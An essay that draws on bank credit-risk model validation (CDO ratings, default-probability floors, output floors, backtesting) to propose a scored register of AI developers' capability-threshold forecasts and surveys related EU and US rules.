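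Standard & Poor's gave the top slices of many CDOs its best rating, AAA, which implied a 0.12% chance of default within five years. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast.

The risk ranking of slices within each CDO could hardly have been wrong, because the contract made the lower slices lose money first. But investors couldn't tell from this ranking how often the top slice would fail. Across markets, even the ranking was wrong, since AAA-rated CDOs turned out to be far riskier than company bonds with much lower ratings.

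One cause was that analysts underestimated how many mortgages would default together. Suppose a security pays in full unless more than 20% of the loans in a very large pool default. The model behind the Basel capital formula gives these chances that it will fail to pay in full:

| Average chance that a loan defaults | Asset correlation of 5% | Asset correlation of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
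| 10% | 2.0% | 12% |

An analyst who correctly estimates the average default rate at 5%, but assumes a correlation of 5% when it is really 20%, underestimates the security's risk by a factor of about 200. If the true default rate is also 10% instead of 5%, the factor is about 1,000. The agencies' data came mostly from years when American house prices had not fallen nationally. A CDO built from many mortgage pools looked diversified, but a national fall in prices hit all the pools at once.

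The agencies also had a financial reason to be optimistic, because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could choose between agencies. The capital rules encouraged banks to buy these securities, because an American bank needed only a fifth as much capital for a AAA-rated slice as for an ordinary company loan. Behn and colleagues cite Viral Acharya's argument that such low requirements made mortgage securities so popular that they endangered the whole financial system.

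An AI developer can make the same mistake when it estimates how well its safeguards work together. If three safeguards each fail against 5% of attacks and the failures are independent, one attack in 8,000 gets past all of them, but if the same attacks defeat all three, one in 20 gets through.

### Margins, floors and limits on modelling

After the crisis, regulators made low estimates harder to use. European guidelines from 2017 require the margin of conservatism in a bank's estimated probabilities of default to cover known flaws in its data or methods, changes such as looser lending standards, and ordinary statistical error.

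Even a bank whose estimates are right on average needs a margin for statistical error. Suppose it estimates a 1% probability of default for a group of home loans, but the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Capital based on 1% is supposed to be enough in all but one year in 1,000. By the Basel formula, it would fall short in about one year in 540, because a true figure of 1.5% raises the chance of a shortfall by more than 0.5% lowers it. *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, a staff paper from the European Banking Authority (EBA), proposes a correction that restores the intended confidence level.

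The Basel rules also set a minimum PD, or floor. Another EBA staff paper, *A Rationale of the PD Floor under the IRB Framework* (2025), explains that the usual justification is that PDs are hard to estimate when defaults are rare. In 2017 the Basel Committee raised the floor from 0.03% to 0.05% for most loans. The higher floor would have done little to correct the German banks' estimates, because the average PD in their safest group was already 0.06%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%.

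The 2017 reforms also introduced an output floor, which limits the total capital a bank can save by using models. A bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, the sum of its loans and other assets after adjusting each for risk. Under the floor, the total a bank uses must be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard rules. If the standard rules give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, it must use €72.5 billion. The bank then gains nothing by lowering its PD estimates further. But it also saves no capital by replacing a risky loan with a safer one that the standard rules treat the same way, so it has less reason to rank its borrowers well.

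In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to stop banks using their own models for large companies and other banks, which rarely default. In response, the IIF (2016), an international banking association, supported the Committee's goal of reducing variation between banks' results. Under the compromise the Committee settled on, banks can still estimate how likely these borrowers are to default, but they can no longer estimate how much they would lose in a default, for which they have even less data. A bank with ten defaults in 10,000 loans can roughly estimate its default rate, but it has only ten examples of how much it recovers afterwards.

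Governments have adopted the reforms at different speeds, and the consultancy Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* calls their implementation "fragmented". The European Union began applying them in January 2025. Its output floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use a lower standard charge for an unrated company if their own PD for it is no more than 0.5%, so the floor depends partly on the estimates it is meant to limit.

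The United Kingdom plans to start in January 2027. In the United States, the largest banks already have to meet the standard requirement as well as the modelled one, so they can't use models to go below the standard requirement. In 2023, American regulators proposed removing banks' credit models from the capital rules, but they never adopted the proposal in that form.

### Whether the repairs worked

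European banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) are now too high more often than too low. According to EBA (2026), the average PD is above the ten-year default rate for every type of loan. In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) found that PDs for small and medium-sized companies were about 1.5 times the default rate between 2017 and 2024.

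Banks varied widely around the average. In a typical year, a tenth of banks had PDs below about half their default rate, and another tenth had PDs more than seven times their default rate. When Casellina and colleagues applied the binomial test to each grade, 16.7% of lending was in grades whose PDs were too low. That share fell to about 3% when they allowed for correlation between borrowers and between years. Raising the failed PDs enough to pass would lower banks' overall capital ratio by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

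The true share of lending with PDs that are too low could be more than 3%, because tests that allow for correlation miss many errors, and these years included no credit crisis like that of 2008. Even so, the results are much better than those from Germany. Casellina and colleagues attribute the improvement over time to better data and larger margins of conservatism. But a bank that based its lending decisions on PDs with such large margins would turn away some good customers.

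Comparisons between banks are still unreliable. The European Banking Authority sorted banks into four groups by their past default rates and found that groups with higher default rates generally had higher estimated probabilities of default (PDs), but the ranges overlapped heavily. For loans to companies, the two groups with the lowest default rates were hard to tell apart by their PDs. A supervisor who used PDs to decide which bank had the riskiest borrowers would often choose the wrong one.

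National supervisors also reviewed the estimates. In several types of lending, they judged 10% to 13% of the estimates too low without good reason, but they rarely judged more than 5% of them too high. Banks were supposed to repair most of their models by January 2022, yet some did not expect to finish until 2026.

### Who checks the estimates

Banks have their models checked by people who did not build them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) notes that the Basel Committee's report of that year describes good practice for these independent validators, including how banks organise them and what they do at each stage of a model's development. Independence helps only if validators can delay a model or force changes to it. They also work for the bank, which benefits from low estimates of risk, so supervisors need to do their own checks.

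One such check is to require banks to use the same estimates in daily business, such as approving loans, because a bank should be reluctant to rely on figures it knows are wrong. German supervisors would not approve a model until the bank had used it for at least three years. But a bank can still report one view of risk and charge interest based on another, as the German banks seem to have done.

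Supervisors can look for such gaps by comparing a bank's different estimates of the same risk. European banks estimate probabilities of default (PDs) for their published accounts as well as for regulators, and the European Banking Authority now collects both sets. For one large group of company loans, the typical bank's accounting PD was 81% of its regulatory PD, as expected, because regulatory PDs include margins and floors. At about a quarter of banks, however, the accounting PD was higher. That gives a supervisor a reason to ask for an explanation, though it doesn't prove bias, because accounting estimates respond more to current economic conditions. Outsiders can similarly compare Anthropic's November 2026 statements to investors with its verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2.

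Supervisors also compare banks' estimates with each other, which can expose a bank whose estimates are unusually low, but not an error that all banks share. Plosser and Santos warn that banks might start to report what they expect other banks to report instead of what they believe. Since 2015, the range of PDs for company loans among the middle 90% of banks has narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5, but this could be due to imitation as well as accuracy.

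European banks must also decide in advance how far outcomes can differ from forecasts before they question a model, so they can't choose the standard after seeing the result. The rule, which the EBA quotes in an answer about calibration, allows for the business cycle, but if defaults stay above the forecast, the bank must raise its estimates. This leaves more room for argument than the zones for trading losses, where the number of exceptions determines the extra capital.

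The best-known guide to this kind of organisation was SR 11-7, which American regulators issued in 2011 and replaced on 17 April 2026. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the regulators, says the new guidance still covers validation and comparisons with outcomes but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance.

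The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. An AI developer can still learn from SR 11-7, but it can't cite the new guidance as a standard for its own models.

### Why not use simpler rules?

Given the German results, Behn and colleagues think that simpler rules which leave banks less discretion might work better. A regulator could abandon models and require the same capital for every company loan. The standard rules of the time did this for unsecured loans to companies without a credit rating, requiring €8 of capital for each €100 lent. That was too much for the safest group of German loans, which needed €6.10 based on actual default rates, and far too little for the riskiest group, which needed €14.30.

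Banks can exploit a flat capital requirement without misreporting anything. If two loans require the same capital and one pays more interest because it is riskier, a bank has a reason to choose the riskier one. This was a common criticism of the first Basel rules, from 1988, and the reason regulators replaced them.

Banks can also exploit rules based on outside credit ratings. Santos and co-authors (2018) show that, among loans with the same rating, a bank can choose those most likely to default in a general downturn. These loans pay more interest but require no extra capital. In their US data, banks with less capital chose shared loans with more of this risk. Ratings that are right on average are therefore not enough to stop a bank from collecting loans that are likely to default together.

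An output floor combines the two kinds of rule. A bank that underestimates its PDs can reduce its capital only as far as the floor, and one that fills its books with the riskiest loans in each standard category should see its modelled requirement rise. That increase still depends on the bank's own PDs. If a bank both chooses riskier loans and underestimates their risk, the floor sets a minimum for its capital but doesn't make up the rest of the shortfall.

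## A validation routine for capability forecasts

German banks recorded a probability of default for each loan before anyone knew the outcome, so researchers could later show that the banks had underestimated their risks. Outsiders can rarely check AI developers in this way. Developers could start to build a similar record by forecasting whether one of their models will cross a capability threshold within six months, because they will know the outcome by the end of that period.

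A developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator could keep such a record by following six steps. Each step is established practice in some field, but most have so far only been proposed for use with AI capability thresholds.

| Step | Where it is established | Status for AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Define the crossing so that outsiders could agree it happened | Banks' 90-day rule for default | Partly done, but many thresholds are vague |
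| Record a dated probability before training or testing | Forecasting tournaments, bank ratings | Partly done under the EU's Code of Practice |
| Resolve every forecast | Forecasting tournaments, banks | Proposal |
| Pool the records of several developers | Bank supervisors' studies | Proposal |
| Score order and calibration separately | Banks | Proposal |
| Fix the consequences of bad forecasts in advance | Rules on banks' trading losses | Proposal |

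### Writing a forecast that outsiders can check

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a form for such a forecast. The developer enters the probability that it will exceed its current highest risk tier within a given number of months, along with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the timing. The developer also gives its reasons, assumptions and main uncertainties. The form has no space to record how the previous forecast turned out, so a register would have to add one.

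The same template shows how specific a threshold can be. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two evaluators with the same challenges would usually agree on whether a model had done this. They would agree much less often on whether a model more than doubles the speed of researchers' work, which is one of the template's criteria for automated research. METR and Anthropic spent months on a similar question in 2026.

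A complete entry might read: "On 4 January 2027, we estimate a 10% chance that by 4 July at least one of our models, released or not, will solve at least 20 of 40 secret eight-hour hacking challenges. An outside evaluator will run the test on a version that doesn't refuse." The entry covers unreleased models because a developer could otherwise keep a model that reached this score from counting by delaying its release.

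A precise test may still miss the danger that the threshold describes. The developer can guard against this by also forecasting whether a named panel will judge that a model meets the threshold as worded. If models keep passing the test but the panel keeps disagreeing, the developer needs a better test. A panel that "cannot rule out" a crossing should have a fixed period to gather more evidence, since OpenAI needed only a few weeks to settle the question for Astra. After that, the panel should state a probability, and the scorer can count 60% as 0.6 of a crossing.

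The developer should make one forecast before training a model and another before testing it. The first shows whether safeguards are likely to be ready in time. The second is easier because by then the developer has seen the model's early scores. Scoring the two together would therefore make the developer's foresight look better than it is. If the developer cancels the training run, the scorer should mark the forecast as void, because it was about a model that nobody built.

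### Secret forecasts and changing thresholds

A forecast can reveal a company's plans, so developers will want to keep some entries secret. A developer can still prove that it hasn't altered an entry by publishing the entry's hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Anyone who later sees the forecast can recalculate the hash, which would be different if the developer had changed 10% to 20%. The developer should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, or a rival could find the forecast by hashing every likely percentage.

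Hashes don't stop a developer from filing several contradictory forecasts and revealing only the best one. To prevent that, the developer should number its entries and show all of them to an outside auditor. In its template for less advanced developers, METR already suggests that every three to six months companies share with an auditor their estimates of when they will reach a threshold. For each period, the public needs only the number of forecasts, the number of threshold crossings they implied and the number that happened. Competitors would learn very little from these figures.

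Thresholds that change are harder to deal with. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a log of changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A developer that changes a threshold should resolve existing forecasts under the old definition and make forecasts under both definitions for one more period. If nobody can apply the old definition any longer, forecasts made under it are void.

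A developer could abuse this rule by voiding its failures. The scorer should therefore also report the record with every void forecast counted as a crossing. Suppose a register has 20 forecasts, of which two ended in crossings and three are void. The true number of crossings is then between two and five. If each forecast gave a 10% chance, two crossings would be expected, but five would be a warning sign.

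### Twenty forecasts

OpenAI's framework has only six thresholds, so a single company's record would grow slowly. Suppose instead that four developers each forecast five thresholds, giving each one a 10% chance of being crossed within six months. The developers' thresholds don't have to match, because the scorer compares each forecast with its own outcome. If the forecasts are right, the scorer should expect two crossings out of 20. The table assumes that crossings are independent and sorts the possible results into zones like those bank supervisors use for trading losses.

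| Zone | Crossings | Chance if 10% is right | Chance if the true figure is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 95.7% | 41% |
| Yellow | 5 or 6 | 4.1% | 37% |
| Red | 7 or more | 0.24% | 21% |

Correct forecasts end up in the yellow zone or worse 4.3% of the time. If the true chance is 25%, two and a half times the forecast, they end up in those zones only 59% of the time. A green result is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are good.

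Real forecasts will have different probabilities. The scorer can add up these probabilities to get the expected number of crossings, and use a simulation to find how many crossings would be surprising.

Pooling can hide one bad forecaster. Suppose three of one developer's five forecasts end in crossings and the other developers have none. The pooled total of three is still green, but if that developer's 10% forecasts were right, three or more crossings would occur less than 1% of the time. The scorer should also look at each developer separately, and treat an odd result only as a reason to ask questions, because with many developers, one will eventually have a bad record by chance.

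A common shock weakens the evidence. In the extreme case, the four developers have the same five thresholds and adopt new training methods so quickly that whenever one crosses a threshold, they all do. The 20 forecasts then cover only five independent events, and crossings come in groups of four. Correct forecasts would reach the red zone 8.1% of the time instead of 0.24%, because two groups are enough. To keep false alarms below 5%, the scorer would have to require at least 12 crossings, which would occur only 10% of the time if the true chance were 25%.

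Twenty forecasts are arguably too few, but four developers could make 80 in two years. If those were independent, the scorer could set the limit at 14 crossings. This would give about a 95% chance of catching forecasts that were two and a half times too low, and a less than 3% chance of a false alarm. If the developers always crossed together, the 80 forecasts would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the chance of catching the error would fall back to 59%.

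### Widening the buffer before the proof arrives

At the pace in Anthropic's example, effective training scale could grow 81-fold during the two years it takes to get that result. A developer should therefore widen its safety buffer as soon as the record suggests that its forecasts are too low, even if they have not yet failed a test.

One way to do this is to multiply new forecasts by a correction that grows with each surprise:

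correction = (actual crossings + 2) / (expected crossings + 2)

The 2s have the same effect as an earlier record of two expected crossings and two actual ones, so they stop one surprise from changing the forecasts too much. With two expected crossings, the correction is 1.25 after three actual crossings, 1.5 after four and 1.75 after five. The choice of 2 is a judgement, and a larger number would make the correction respond more slowly.

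Suppose the 20 forecasts end in four crossings, which is still green. The developer would then treat its next forecast of 10% as 15%. If the four crossings were one event shared by four companies, the scorer should count one crossing against an expected 0.5, which gives a correction of 1.2 and a forecast of 12%. A developer that prepares safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing is above 11% would prepare them in either case, even though no statistical test has failed. The developer can narrow the buffer later if the extra caution proves unnecessary.

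The correction should not fall below 1 after a half-year with no crossings, because 20 correct forecasts of 10% produce no crossings 12% of the time. The scorer should also keep the original forecasts in the register instead of replacing them with the corrected ones, so that people can tell whether the forecasters themselves are improving.

### Consequences and incentives

Britain's bank supervisor, the PRA, already expects banks to set standards for both calibration and ranking, and to have policies for what to do if a rating system falls short. For capability forecasts, a yellow result could require the developer to test twice as often and have an outside reviewer examine every unexpected crossing. After a red result, the developer could lose the right to rely on its own forecasts. It would then have to apply the next tier's safeguards immediately and keep them until the reviewer accepted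 a better method.

These consequences give developers a reason to misstate their forecasts. A company can postpone expensive safeguards by forecasting a low chance of crossing the capability threshold, or impress investors by forecasting a high one. Linking safeguards to forecasts discourages both, because a high forecast means paying for safeguards now and a series of low ones leads to a larger correction later. But a company that cares mainly about its next release may accept the later correction. If safeguards begin at 11%, an auditor should be suspicious of a register full of 10% forecasts.

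A developer can also influence the outcome, whereas a bank can't easily stop a borrower from missing payments. An AI developer can avoid recording a crossing by testing its model half-heartedly, or produce one in a model that lacks the dangerous capability by training it on tasks like those in the test. Outside evaluators should therefore keep the tasks secret, replace them regularly and do the testing themselves. Few companies could rely on their own auditors for this, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for involving internal audit.

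Regulators should fine developers for missing or altered register entries, not for wrong forecasts. A fine for every unexpected crossing would encourage developers to hide crossings or give every threshold a 50% chance. California's SB 53 already allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, so a developer that wrote a register into its framework might be fined for skipping an entry. But Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the threat of a fine may also discourage developers from making such specific promises.

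### Scoring the order

Twenty identical forecasts of 10% can't show whether a developer knows which thresholds its models will cross first. Suppose the developer instead gives ten thresholds a 2% chance and the other ten an 18% chance. It still expects two crossings. If two happen, both in the 18% group, the forecasts look well calibrated and the AUC is 0.78. But two crossings placed at random would both land in that group 24% of the time, so the scorer has learned little about the developer's ability to rank thresholds.

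The scorer should still report ranking and calibration separately, because errors in each need different fixes. A correction can fix forecasts that are too low, as it did with Marek's, but a developer that gets the order wrong needs better evidence about each threshold, such as harder tests or a new threat model.

### Checks for present ability and for harm

A register suits forecasts of crossing dates, but to judge what a model can do now, a developer can check whether different kinds of test agree. The Frontier Model Forum describes two such tests. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think keeps novices from building a weapon. A threat simulation is an uplift trial that covers a long sequence of steps from an attack. If the model seems to remove the bottleneck but novices in the simulation do no better with the model's help, either the experts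 chose the wrong bottleneck or one of the tests is faulty. The Forum also recommends separating the staff who assess a model from those who develop it.

The developer has no outcomes against which to score its estimates of the probability of serious harm, and an upper bound based on the absence of catastrophes is usually too high to be useful. The developer can learn more from a sensitivity analysis, which shows how wrong each assumption would have to be to change a decision.

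The earlier chain multiplied a 50% chance of a dangerous ability, a 10% chance of an attempt, a 2% chance that the safeguards fail and a 10% chance of success to get a risk of 0.01% a year. If more safeguards are worth buying when the risk is above 0.1% a year, the estimate would have to be ten times too low to change the decision. The chance of a dangerous ability can at most double, so it couldn't change the decision on its own. The chance of an attempt, or of its success, would have to be 100%. The existing safeguards would only have to fail 20% of the time instead of 2%, which is much easier to imagine, so the developer should spend its testing budget on the safeguards.

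Several assumptions can also be wrong at once. If the last three figures were each 2.2 times too low, the total would be more than ten times too low. A good record of forecasting crossings would not rule this out, because it gives no information about how many people will attempt an attack.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a register, but neither the Code nor the state laws in California and New York make developers score their past forecasts.

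The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Companies that sign the Code must estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one tier for each risk must be above the model's current level, so companies should always have another tier to forecast.

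Other parts of the Code would help someone keep a register. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, log every change and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. They must also make best efforts to gather information after release that could improve their estimates of timing. A company's safety margin should allow for uncertainty in its assessments, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A company can hardly judge that accuracy without comparing old assessments with what happened, but the Code doesn't require it to calculate or publish a score.

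The Code's requirements for harm estimates are less strict. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission discussed forecasting with the companies that signed and was considering combining forecasts from across the industry. At the next meeting, on 17 July, they discussed monitoring models after release and companies that might change their safety approach because of a competitor, according to CADE's *EU GPAI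 taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

A combined forecast would probably be more accurate than a typical company's own, as the median was in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But it would not show which company had been wrong. Companies might also copy the average, much as banks might report the default probabilities they expect other banks to report. The Commission could avoid both problems by collecting each company's forecast before showing that company the others.

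The American state laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Those reports could help researchers estimate harm, but few will show when a model crossed a capability threshold.

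New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says that, like California's law, it requires developers to explain their approach to catastrophic risk thresholds. In March 2026, lawmakers limited its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The department also supervises banks, so it should already have staff who know how to compare estimates with outcomes.

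*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would go further, but mentions no requirement to score forecasts in any of them. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, although its original July version included independent audits and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

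The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make good forecasts much more valuable. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and stay within them. A company can only be sure of staying within its limit if it can predict how much capability a training run will add, and CAISI would need a record of past predictions to judge how far to trust new ones. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

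Developers can begin this routine without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could collect the first dated forecasts in January and score them in July.
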